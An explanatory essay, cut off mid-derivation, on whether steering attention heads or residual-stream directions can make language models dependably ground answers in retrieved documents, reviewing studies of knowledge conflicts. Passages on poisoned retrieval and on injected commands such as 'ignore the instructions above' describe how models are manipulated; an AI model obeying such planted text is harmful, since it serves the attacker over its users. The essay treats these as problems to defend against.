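# Can control of a language model's internal mechanisms make its use of supplied documents dependable?

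## Context, memory and what dependable grounding requires

Retrieval-augmented generation is a way to get a language model to answer from documents. A search component finds passages that seem relevant to the user's question, and software adds them to the prompt with the question before the model writes its answer. This lets the model use facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data, and it gives readers passages to check the answer against.

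A language model that answers from supplied documents has two sources of information. One is the context, which is the text supplied with the question, such as retrieved passages or a tool's results. The other is parametric knowledge, or memory, which is whatever the model can answer from its trained weights without supplied text. Usually the two agree, and it doesn't matter which one produced the answer. When they support different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and context reliance is how far the answer then follows the context. Grounding is a stricter requirement that the answer rest on the supplied sources, so that a reader can trace each claim to them.

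Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained models, have found components that shift a model between relying on supplied documents and relying on what it learned in training. If a few components control this choice, an operator might be able to set them and get dependable answers without retraining the model. How useful this would be depends on what "dependable" means.

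### The parts of the model

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector x at one position changes like this:

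x′ = x + the summed outputs of the layer's attention heads

x″ = x′ + the output of the feed-forward layer applied to x′

Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between positions in parallel. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately and holds much of the model's memorized knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

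In the question "What is the capital of France?", the word "France" sits a few positions before the end, but the model predicts the answer at the final position, so it has to move the country information there. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Both attend mostly to the country name and copy it to the final position. One also helps map the country to its capital. The other does not, and it is active in many tasks, including some where the answer comes entirely from the prompt.

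When a passage before the question states that the capital of France is London, heads can carry "London" to the final position much as they carry "France", and support for London and support for Paris are added together in the same vector. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of this test on the small model Pythia-1.4b, with every country paired with every wrong capital (62,992 prompts). The model gave the memorized capital more often when the country's name was more frequent.

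Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an experimenter can change what is added. Removing a head means setting its output to zero and seeing whether the answer changes. Scaling multiplies the output instead, so a factor of 3 amplifies the head. In patching, the experimenter records a head's output in one run, for example without the London sentence, and inserts it into a second run that has the sentence. If the answer flips back to Paris, that head carried some of the passage's influence. Steering changes the residual stream directly, replacing x with x + αv, where v is the steering direction and α sets its strength and sign. A common way to get v is to take the average activations on prompts where the model follows the context and subtract the average on prompts where it answers from memory.

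None of this requires retraining, but it does require white-box access to the model's weights and activations, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have. Researchers have labelled some heads "context heads" and others "memory heads", but these roles are not always fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict.

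### When London is the right answer

Suppose a user supplies the passage that names London as the capital of France and asks for a summary. The summary has to say London, because a model that writes "Paris" has misreported its source. That error would mislead a teacher who wanted to know what a pupil's essay claimed. Now suppose another user asks for the capital of France, and the same passage turns up among the search results. The right answer is then Paris. The passage and the model's memory are the same in both cases and only the request differs, so no fixed level of context reliance can serve both users.

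In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what a model believed, then wrote passages contradicting it. They tested the same conflict in several tasks: copying a sentence, answering from the passage alone, answering from the model's own knowledge, and reporting both views. The conflict barely reduced accuracy at copying. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it, and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it was supposed to use only the passage, its accuracy fell by about 31 points if the passage was implausible. The same model therefore relied too much on the context in one task and too little in the other. Restating the passage in the prompt increased context reliance in both, which helped the passage-only task and hurt the own-knowledge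 task. An internal intervention that only increases context reliance should have the same trade-off.

Models do seem to use supplied data dependably when the task is close to transcription. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) studies models that turn structured data into sentences. Their output scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data was false. A second AI judge found a gap three to four times as large, which is still small.

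Phrasing also affects whether a model follows its context. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded 3,462 false facts in 19 ways each. They measured a context-following rate, C / (C + M), where C counts answers that agree with the context and M counts answers that agree with memory. Across 16 open-weight models, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal wording and appeals to authority produced above-average rates, while "My brother believes" produced a lower rate. This is arguably sensible, but it also gives an advantage to a forger who writes in the style of an encyclopedia.

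### Four situations that call for different behaviour

The case for trusting a document is simplest when the document is correct and the model's memory is outdated. If France really had moved its capital to London after the model's training ended, the model should follow the passage that says so. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports on a real example, using 115 questions about statutes that changed after training. From memory alone, ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 0.18 and 0.21 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law. With passages retrieved from a curated collection of statutes, scores were between 0.78 and 0.88 on every measure. With open web search they were only 0.25 to 0.67, so the source of the documents mattered a good deal.

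A misleading passage is false or irrelevant and leads the model to a wrong answer. It is called a poisoned passage if an attacker planted it for a search to find. In either case the model should rely on its memory, provided that memory is right. But this situation can look exactly like the previous one, because in both a fluent passage contradicts what the model learned. Assuming that the document is newer than the model's memory does not help. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without retrieval, yet a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

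Planting text takes little effort, though it does not always work. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the approach failed for most of the other topics. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that the journalist was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. Inventions like these are probably easier to plant because nothing in the model's memory contradicts them. Other sources do dispute the falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked them, though the AI summaries above search results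 did worse.

Injected instructions are a different kind of problem, in which retrieved text contains hidden commands that the model may obey as if the user had given them. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, give the classic form, a line telling the model to ignore the instructions above and do something else. A page could state correctly that Paris is the capital of France and then tell the model to recommend a particular hotel. The model should use the fact without obeying the command. Reducing the model's reliance on context would lose the fact along with the command, which is one reason defences against injection have developed as a separate line of work.

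Finally, the context may be too thin. Imagine a passage about the French government that never names the capital, and a user who wants answers from the passage only. The model should abstain, even though it could supply "Paris" from memory. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built PFaithBench to test for this. It holds 3,344 questions, each with a sufficient context and a nearly identical insufficient one. In one pair, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the other drops the place and the year. Three error rates follow from the pairing:

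- over-answering: the share of insufficient contexts on which the model answers anyway
- over-abstention: the share of sufficient contexts on which it declines to answer
- leakage: the share of insufficient contexts on which it gives the correct answer, which suggests that the answer came from memory

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open-weight models, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately, and told them to answer only from the context. Thirty-five of them answered from insufficient contexts (over-answering) at a substantially higher rate than they declined to answer from sufficient ones (over-abstention). For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 32.6% and 7.7%. The best performer, Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode, was right on both the sufficient and the insufficient context in a pair 64.4% of the time. Thinking did not help every model, and it raised over-answering in Qwen3.6-27B from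 27.9% to 56.6%.

Insufficient context and misleading context are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one can fail on the other. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) asked three small models the same questions under both conditions and explicitly told them to abstain if the context was insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of the time when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% of the time when one passage had been edited to support a wrong name. In the second case, 63% of the answers repeated that name. The instruction led the models to check whether the passages contained an answer, and the edited passage did. Comparing each answer with the one the model gave without documents reduced the answer rate from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers.

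These two studies seem to conflict. Llama-3.1-8B almost never answered without evidence in Setiawan's test, but over-answered 48.7% of the time on PFaithBench. The difference is probably due to how each study removed the evidence. Setiawan swapped in other passages that lacked the answer, while Zhang and colleagues mostly left the original text in place and removed the one detail that mattered. The second test is harder, and probably closer to what a decent search engine returns when it fails to find the answer.

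### How models behave without intervention

Any internal intervention starts from some default behaviour, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measures fairly cleanly. The study used 9,970 calls to five models and 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about films, books, people and similar topics. In the simplest condition, the model saw a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, and then the question. In another, it answered the question first and was shown a "new source" that disagreed in a later turn of the conversation. A further experiment on 100 of the questions varied the instruction. The table shows, as percentages, how often each model was right with no document (first column) and how often it adopted the false answer (other columns).

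| Model | Right with no document | Lone false sentence | After first giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

By default, then, most of these models adopt almost any confident sentence. Committing to an answer first helps somewhat, especially for well-known facts. After committing, GPT-5.5 still switched on 94.6% of the obscure items but on 71.0% of the famous ones. DeepSeek's low figure in that column is partly due to hedging, since about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

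The wording of the prompt had by far the largest effect. When it told the models to answer only from the document, all five adopted the false answer every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the three closed models adopted the false answer in 6% to 12% of cases. The two open-weight models followed this second instruction much less, which is a problem because outsiders can intervene only on open-weight models.

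Following the document may have been reasonable on the roughly half of questions that the models could not answer correctly from memory, but only Llama was clearly more likely to keep its earlier answer when that answer was correct. It switched on 56.6% of its correct answers and 83.0% of its wrong ones. In a variant where the prompt simply reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it adopted the document's false answer 98.2% of the time when the earlier answer had been right and 98.3% when it had been wrong.

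A more serious worry is that a single blunt sentence is an unusual document. Earlier studies disagreed sharply about whether models follow text that contradicts what they have memorized, and Jeripity Venkata traces part of the disagreement to how the researchers built the conflict. In a substitution conflict, they swap one name or fact and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Models in a 2021 study of this kind kept their memorized answer about 47% of the time. In a coherent conflict, a whole fluent passage supports the false answer, and models in a later study followed such passages about 96% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence directly. The 100% figure for one sentence evidently does not extend to longer texts. In PFaithBench, Llama-3.3-70B was told to answer only from the passage, and it gave the expected answer on 86.4% of questions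 when the passage was true but on 34.5% of the same questions when the passage was counterfactual.

The health study by Amirshahi and colleagues is closer to real use and has clearer stakes. It paired 27 questions about treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, with web pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful, and with pages that a language model had written to mislead. Each model saw one document at a time. With neutrally worded questions, Llama-3 8B reached the medically correct position 81.6% of the time without documents, 93.9% with a helpful document, and 38.3% with a harmful page written by a person. The rate fell to 0.4% with the most adversarial kind of page, which a language model had written from only the question and the wrong conclusion.

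A stronger model did not help much. GPT-5 answered 81.6% of questions correctly without documents, 98.7% with helpful pages and 2.6% with the worst ones. The no-document figures are imprecise because there were so few questions (the 95% interval for both models runs from about 67% to 96%), but a fall to nearly zero is far outside that range. Accuracy held up better on questions about COVID-19, where GPT-5 still got 31.1% right with the worst pages, perhaps because developers had trained harder against misinformation on that subject.

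These numbers allow a rough estimate of when ignoring documents would be the better policy. Suppose an intervention could make Llama-3 8B ignore them completely. It would then score 81.6% whatever the search returned, about 12 points lower than with a helpful document and about 81 points higher than with the worst kind. If those were the only two kinds, ignoring documents would be better once more than about 13% of them were of the worst kind. That proportion depends on the document collection and can't be determined from the model's internals. Real systems also supply several documents at once, which reduces the harm from a bad one. When questions were phrased in a way that leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time with one of the worst pages alone and 39% to 45% of the time with a helpful page beside it.

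### Four tests of dependability

An intervention can change how a model uses documents without making the answers dependable. Four tests help to tell the difference.

An internal intervention has to change the behaviour it targets. If the aim is a faithful summary of the passage about London, the output should shift from "Paris" to "London" on most such requests, and by more than a well-chosen prompt would achieve. That is hard to beat, because changing the instruction alone shifted the outputs of the five models in Jeripity Venkata's study by 29 to 94 percentage points, at no cost and without access to the models' internals.

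An intervention that makes a model report the supplied passage correctly must leave its other behaviour unchanged. The model should still write fluently, reason as well as before, refuse the same requests, and abstain when the context doesn't contain enough information. Researchers can easily miss side effects when they score only how the model handles the conflict they set out to fix, and later measurements of steering have found some.

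Dependable grounding has to hold under misleading or hostile input. Many tests of context reliance count the document's answer as correct by definition, so a model can score higher by accepting false claims more readily. An intervention therefore also needs testing on false passages, passages planted by an attacker, and injected instructions, preferably with an attacker who knows about the intervention.

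The control has to carry over to other models and tasks. The positions of the two heads in GPT-2 small don't carry over to Llama or Qwen, so their counterparts, if any exist, have to be found again in each model. Even within one model, success on one-sentence conflicts about capital cities is weak evidence that the control will work on a page of medical advice, where the false claim may be spread over several paragraphs and the user's question may already favour it.

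## Attention heads whose role changes with the kind of conflict

If one set of attention heads carries the document's answer to the final position and another set carries the model's memorized answer, an operator could choose between the two by switching off one of the sets. Jin, Cao and colleagues reported such sets in the middle and late layers of several models in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). They called the heads that contribute to the memorized answer memory heads and those that contribute to the document's answer context heads. They wrote that when the two sources conflict, these heads "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity".

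Their method, PH3, scores each head by path patching, a stricter form of patching. Take the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". To find out how much one head contributes to "Rome", the experimenter:

1. runs the model on this prompt and records the output of every head
2. runs it on a copy in which a meaningless token replaces "Rome", and records the outputs again
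3. runs the original prompt once more with every head frozen at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2

The head's score is the drop in the document's lead over memory, averaged over many prompts:

score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the first run − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the third run

A positive score means the head supported the document's answer, and a negative score means it worked against that answer. Freezing the other heads keeps changes in them from affecting the measurement. For memory heads, the experimenter blanks out the country's name instead. PH3 then zeroes out the heads that work most strongly against the answer the operator wants, usually about 5% of all heads.

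On questions about capitals, pruning attention heads to favor memorized answers raised the average share of such answers from 49.7% to 93.7% in eight small models from the GPT, OPT, Pythia and Llama 2 families. Pruning heads to favor the document instead raised the share of answers taken from it from 50.3% to 88.8%. Pruning the heads found on capitals also worked for other relations, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorized answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. Jin and colleagues called the heads universal, which seems stronger than these numbers support.

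PH3 also beat prompting by a wide margin, but the prompts were a weak baseline. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory cut its share of memorized answers from 59.2% to 12.5%, presumably because a model that old doesn't follow instructions. On ordinary search questions with five retrieved passages, recall rose by only 4 to 7 points in the three models tested. In GPT-2 XL, raising the share of heads pruned from 3% to 5% lost about two fifths of the gain. Jin and colleagues noted that the pruned heads may do other work, but they did not study how pruning affects the models' other abilities.

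### The same heads under a longer passage

PH3 identified its attention heads using one-sentence conflicts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the conflict takes another form. They used Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and capitals it could already name. They asked each question with no document, with a single false sentence (a substitution conflict), and with a fluent false paragraph (a coherent conflict). The paragraph might state that Beijing is the capital of France, then describe the city's landmarks and its central place in French politics and art.

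The researchers first removed whole attention and feed-forward modules, one layer at a time, and measured the probability of the memorized answer. Removing almost any module lowered this probability when the model had no document and raised it when the model had the false paragraph. With the single sentence, some removals raised it and others lowered it. Across 26 layers, only six attention modules and one feed-forward module raised the probability in all three versions when removed. This is a reason for caution about later methods that suppress feed-forward layers.

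Next they removed heads one at a time. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer in one-sentence conflicts, and shows the effect of removing the same heads in paragraph-length conflicts.

| Head removed | Document's answer, one sentence | Document's answer, paragraph | Memorized answer, one sentence | Memorized answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
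| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these the top "context heads". The name is confusing because removing a head that supported the document should make the document's answer less likely, but here it became more likely. The effect of removing either of the last two heads reverses with the kind of conflict. An operator who removed head 3 of layer 9 to make Gemma follow its documents would succeed with one false or updated sentence, but would make Gemma less likely to follow them with a paragraph. Four heads, tested in one model on one type of fact, are too few to estimate how common reversals are, but they show that an influential head need not have a fixed role.

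They also found that the benefits of removing individual heads don't add up when several are removed together. For this test, they used the paragraph version and tried to recover the memorized answer. They used a small part of the data to rank heads by how much removing each one alone helped, then removed several at once on the rest.

| Heads removed together | Probability of the memorized answer |
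|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

All ten heads had helped individually, yet removing ten was worse than removing three.

### Why a head's effect depends on earlier layers

At the final position, a head outputs a weighted sum over the positions in the text:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ · W vⱼ

Here aⱼ is how strongly the head attends to position j, vⱼ is the information it reads there, and W is a fixed matrix that converts this information into a change to the residual stream. The head computes both aⱼ and vⱼ from the residual stream, which contains the output of earlier layers. Lengthening the passage or removing an earlier head changes that output, so a later head with the same weights can attend to different words and support a different answer.

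This also explains why path patching can mislead. It scores each head while holding all the others fixed. When PH3 prunes 5% of the heads at once, the outputs of the remaining heads can change, and the scores don't account for those changes.

Li and colleagues work through the problem in a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. The toy model has two tasks. In the recall task, a subject such as China appears among filler words and the right output is a memorized fact about it. In the copying task, a trigger word appears with some other word after it, and when the trigger appears again, the right output is that same following word. The first head labels each position with the word before it. The second head uses these labels to find the word that followed the trigger, but it also attends to known subjects and writes the facts associated with them. When a prompt contains both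 a trigger pair and a subject, the memorized fact wins if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

where C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the copied word and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the two answers.

When copying wins, both heads look like context heads. But removing the first head also removes the labels that the second head needs to find the word after the trigger, so the second head becomes a memory head. Pruning both heads therefore destroys the memorized answer that the operator wanted. Li and colleagues call this sharing of roles "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory". They also prove, under strong simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training on the two tasks produces such a double-purpose head.

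Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, also found heads whose roles depend on the task, though the problem was different. Small Pythia models had to infer a labelling rule from four examples, and some heads supported the correct label while others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. In Pythia-410M, one group of heads suppressed correct answers on one of these rule tasks, supported them when the task was to give antonyms, and suppressed them again when it was to give capitals. Here, though, the effects of removing groups nearly added up. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's score by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. Removals therefore don't always counteract each other, but an operator has to check whether they do.

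### Just Run Twice

Li and colleagues designed a remedy called JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), which can push a model towards memory or towards the context. It first selects heads, using only four examples in the main experiments:

1. Write each example in all three versions (no document, one false sentence, false paragraph) and mark which answer is wanted.
2. For each head, add scaled copies of its own output, some positive and some negative, and record how the probability of the wanted answer changes.
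3. Discard any head that makes the wanted answer less likely in any of the three versions.
4. From the remaining heads, keep the best ones to amplify and the best ones to suppress, five of each in the smaller models and ten in the larger ones.

To answer a question, the model then runs twice. The first run is normal, and the software saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, it adds a scaled copy of each saved output to what the head now produces:

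new output = output in second run + β × output saved from first run

The factor β is positive for heads to amplify and negative for heads to suppress. This resembles adding a steering direction, except that the added vector comes from the prompt, so it differs between questions.

The toy model shows why the first run matters. With β = −1, subtracting the first head's saved output cancels its current output exactly, as pruning would. The second head then produces the memorized fact. JuICE subtracts what the second head produced in the first run, which was mostly the copied word, so the memorized fact remains. Pruning the second head would have removed the fact too.

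Li and colleagues tested JuICE on 11 datasets and six base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Six of the datasets covered facts about capitals, official languages, athletes, authors, company founders and company headquarters. On these, the model was supposed to give the correct memorized answer despite a false document. All the heads were selected using the capitals data. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The document was the false paragraph in every column of figures except the first.

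| Model | No document, no intervention | No intervention | PH3 | JuICE heads, one run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1 | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5 | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.7 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |
| Olmo 7B | 77.0 | 1.8 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| Phi-2 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 59.8 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 63.5 |

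In four of the six models, JuICE brought accuracy close to or above its level without any document. The second run added between 3 and 21 points. On the versions without a document, JuICE kept average accuracy about the same or raised it.

After PH3 pruned heads found on capitals, Llama 3 stayed accurate when either the topic or the passage length changed, but not when both did. Its accuracy on capitals was 94.1% after a false sentence and 92.4% after a false paragraph. On authors, it was 87.4% after a false sentence but 4.9% after a false paragraph. A developer who tested each change separately would have missed this failure.

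For the other five datasets, the correct answer was instead the one supported by the context. JuICE had the highest average in all six models, but its gain over no intervention ranged from 4 points in Phi-2 to 32 in Llama 2. Four of these datasets are sentence-completion tasks, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". They test whether a model follows an unusual instruction more than whether it reads a document. JuICE's heads were selected using the proverb-ending data, and Llama 3's accuracy on that dataset rose from 24.5% to 75.4%.

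The remaining dataset, NQ-Swap, is the closest to retrieval. It pairs each search question with a passage in which a different answer replaces the original. JuICE scored between 13.0% and 58.4%. Context-aware decoding, a simpler method that does not modify any heads, amplifies the difference between the model's output probabilities with and without the passage. It outscored JuICE by 11 to 24 points in three of the six models. So the evidence that JuICE can make a model ignore a document is much stronger than the evidence that it can make a model use one.

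Rewording the prompts also reduced its accuracy. With paraphrased templates, Llama 3's average on false paragraphs fell from 84.7% to 70.7%, and on athletes from 95.9% to 63.3%. Li and colleagues call this highly robust, which is fair in comparison with the unaided model's 1.6%. But real prompts vary far more than their templates. In *Memory vs. Context?*, which tested 31 models without intervening on them, changing only the wording of the question moved the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. Placing an unrelated 128-token passage about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false sentence from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, while similar filler lowered it by as much as 39 points in some Ministral models. Heads selected because they help in three versions of a conflict may not help in a fourth.

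JuICE also requires someone to write labelled examples, and it needs further labelled data to tune the scaling factors. Each answer takes two runs and extra memory for the saved outputs. It is unclear how much JuICE adds to a good prompt for current models. The six base models scored between 0% and 25% when told to ignore the false paragraph, but models trained to follow instructions respond far better, as Jeripity Venkata's results for the closed models show.

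The larger limitation is that someone has to choose the direction, and neither direction suits a search tool that returns both correct and false documents.

### How far head sets carry over between tasks

Three studies from 2026 bear on whether an operator can find the attention heads once and use them everywhere, though none directly tests a conflict between a document and the model's memory.

The most encouraging is by Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They studied a simple distraction in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word, although the first sentence is true and irrelevant. For 19 types of relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the correct answer's lead over the distractor, and measured

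recovery = (lead after removal − lead with distractor) / (lead without distractor − lead with distractor)

A value of 1 means the removal exactly undid the distraction. A single list of heads found on a mixture of relations reached 1.46 on average, slightly better than lists made for each relation separately (1.40). Heads that the separate searches seldom found had almost no effect (0.08). The separate searches therefore find many of the same heads, although a list made for one relation still works best on that relation.

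Two things limit what an operator can conclude from this result. First, values above 1 mean that removing the heads pushed the model further from the earlier sentence than the distraction had pulled the model towards it. This could do harm when the earlier sentence is the right source, though Zheng and Shi did find that ordinary completions and simple uses of context survived. Second, the distractor was always one short true sentence, so the result shows that the same heads are shared across topics but doesn't show whether removing them would work on a paragraph.

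Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied conflicts within the prompt. Models had to infer a rule from several worked examples, one of which was wrong, and the wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average. The researchers identified two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend unusually strongly to certain positions and change their output sharply when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", in late layers, show the largest drop in support for the correct rule when the wrong example appears.

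They then compared the top 20 heads of each kind across two tasks, inferring an arithmetic operation and learning the meanings of invented words. In Qwen3-4B, the tasks shared 10 of the 20 susceptible heads but only 4 of the 20 vulnerability heads. Both overlaps are larger than chance would produce, since the model has over a thousand heads and the expected overlap is less than one. The susceptible heads are in later layers, and they may overlap more because they act on competing answers after earlier layers have done the work specific to each task.

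Removing ten vulnerability heads found on the invented-word task improved performance on the arithmetic task by only 3.8% on average across models. Even within one task, the benefit varied erratically with the number of heads removed. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five heads had no effect, removing eight improved performance by 11%, and removing ten improved it by 8%.

A fixed list of heads may not suit even one whole answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracks which heads retrieve information from the context as a model writes, and finds that they change from one token to the next. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens, only 28% to 51% were active at both. PH3 and JuICE were developed mostly on answers a few words long, such as the name of a city. In a summary of several paragraphs, the heads that matter for the first claim may differ from those that matter for the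 tenth.

### When memory itself is inconsistent

Training data often contains several answers to the same question, so a model set to rely on memory may have more than one stored answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four small models on short biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person attended. They did the same with DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts, to which they added contradicting versions. Then they tried to switch each model from one stored answer to the other by intervening on up to 30 attention heads.

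A version of JuICE that amplified the heads supporting the wanted answer was usually the best method on real facts. It switched 84% to 99% of answers about invented people, depending on the model, but only 48% to 78% of answers about real people. Setting heads to zero switched 33% to 52% of answers about real people. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how specialised the heads are. After they discarded heads that supported both answers, fewer heads remained for real facts than for invented ones (about 5 against 7 in Qwen3-4B). Using only the remaining heads raised JuICE's success on real facts to between 56% and 87%.

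These rates count a switch to the chosen answer as a success, whether or not that answer is true. Pham and colleagues also selected the heads separately for each question, using both competing answers, which an operator would not normally have. When they instead patched only heads that ranked highly in at least half of the cases, success on real facts fell to between 3% and 29%. Their search was coarse, and they don't rule out that a better one would find a common set of heads. But the evidence so far suggests that which heads resolve a conflict within the model's memory depends largely on the fact in dispute.

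## One direction that shifts the choice between context and memory

Attention heads are hard to control because their roles can reverse with the kind of conflict, and their combined effect isn't the sum of their individual effects. But they all write to the same residual stream. If a model chooses between context and memory somewhere in its middle layers, that stream should contain the choice whichever heads produced it, and an operator could change it there. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, largely controls the choice.

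### A task with the choice written into the prompt

Minder and colleagues state in each prompt whether the model should answer from the context or from memory. A prompt contains a context ("The capital of France is London"), a question ("What is the capital of France?") and an intent, which is either "Only consider the context" or "Ignore the context". The right answer is London under the first intent and Paris under the second. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference in the model's activations must come from the intent.

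They score models by pair accuracy, the share of context–question pairs that the model answers correctly under both intents:

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ [right when told to use the context] × [right when told to use memory]

Each bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model scores 0 if it always repeats the passage or always ignores it. Pair accuracy is never higher than accuracy under either intent alone.

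The main dataset, BaseFakepedia, consists of coherent paragraphs that contradict the model's memory. One paragraph describes Pasi Rautiainen as a Finnish-born artist whom Tunisia made an honorary citizen, and the model has to give Rautiainen's citizenship. Two other datasets require some reasoning. In one, the model has to combine the claims that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London. In the other, the context redefines part of an arithmetic expression. If it states that 5 = 9, then (5 + 1)/2 becomes 5 instead of 3.

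To look for the mechanism behind this task, Minder and colleagues first needed a model that did the task well. They fine-tuned the attention weights of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 2,048 examples, which brought its pair accuracy on BaseFakepedia to about 90%. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt instead gave 88%, but accuracy then fell much more than with fine-tuning when the questions needed an extra step of reasoning. Both methods did far worse on arithmetic.

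### Where the model settles the choice

The researchers used patching to find the layers that process the intent. They copied attention outputs at the final position from a source prompt into a target prompt that differed only in the intent, and checked whether the model switched to the source prompt's answer.

Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are more than four billion possible sets of layers to copy. The search narrows these down by also checking which answer is most probable at an intermediate layer, using the model itself to translate that layer's vector into word probabilities.

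1. Copy the attention outputs of the earliest layers, adding one layer at a time, until the source answer reaches a probability of 88% at some layer.
2. Drop layers from the start of this range until the probability falls below that level.
3. If later layers suppress the source answer again, copy their outputs too, until the source answer leads by 30 percentage points at the end.

Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between memory and context in either direction. These layers seem to carry the choice of source rather than the answer itself, because when the researchers switched the model from memory to context, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24.

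They then searched for the layers that load each answer, using prompts with the same intent but different answers. Layer 24 was necessary for both. The context's answer could enter entirely through layers after 23, while the memorized answer entered mainly through layers 13 to 18, and also through layer 24. So the model seems to choose a source by about layer 16 and then load the answer, though these two steps are less clearly separated for the memorized answer. More than one set of layers can flip an answer, and the search finds only one.

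### Setting one coordinate

The next step was to look for a single direction in the residual stream that carries the intent. Let u be a vector of length 1. The matrix P = uuᵀ projects any vector onto the line through u, so the residual stream vector h splits into two parts:

h = (I − P)h + Ph

Here I is the identity matrix, Ph is the part of h that lies along the line, and (I − P)h is everything else. Minder and colleagues took the vector at the final position after layer 16 and swapped only the part along the line:

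h̃ = (I − P)h_target + P h_source

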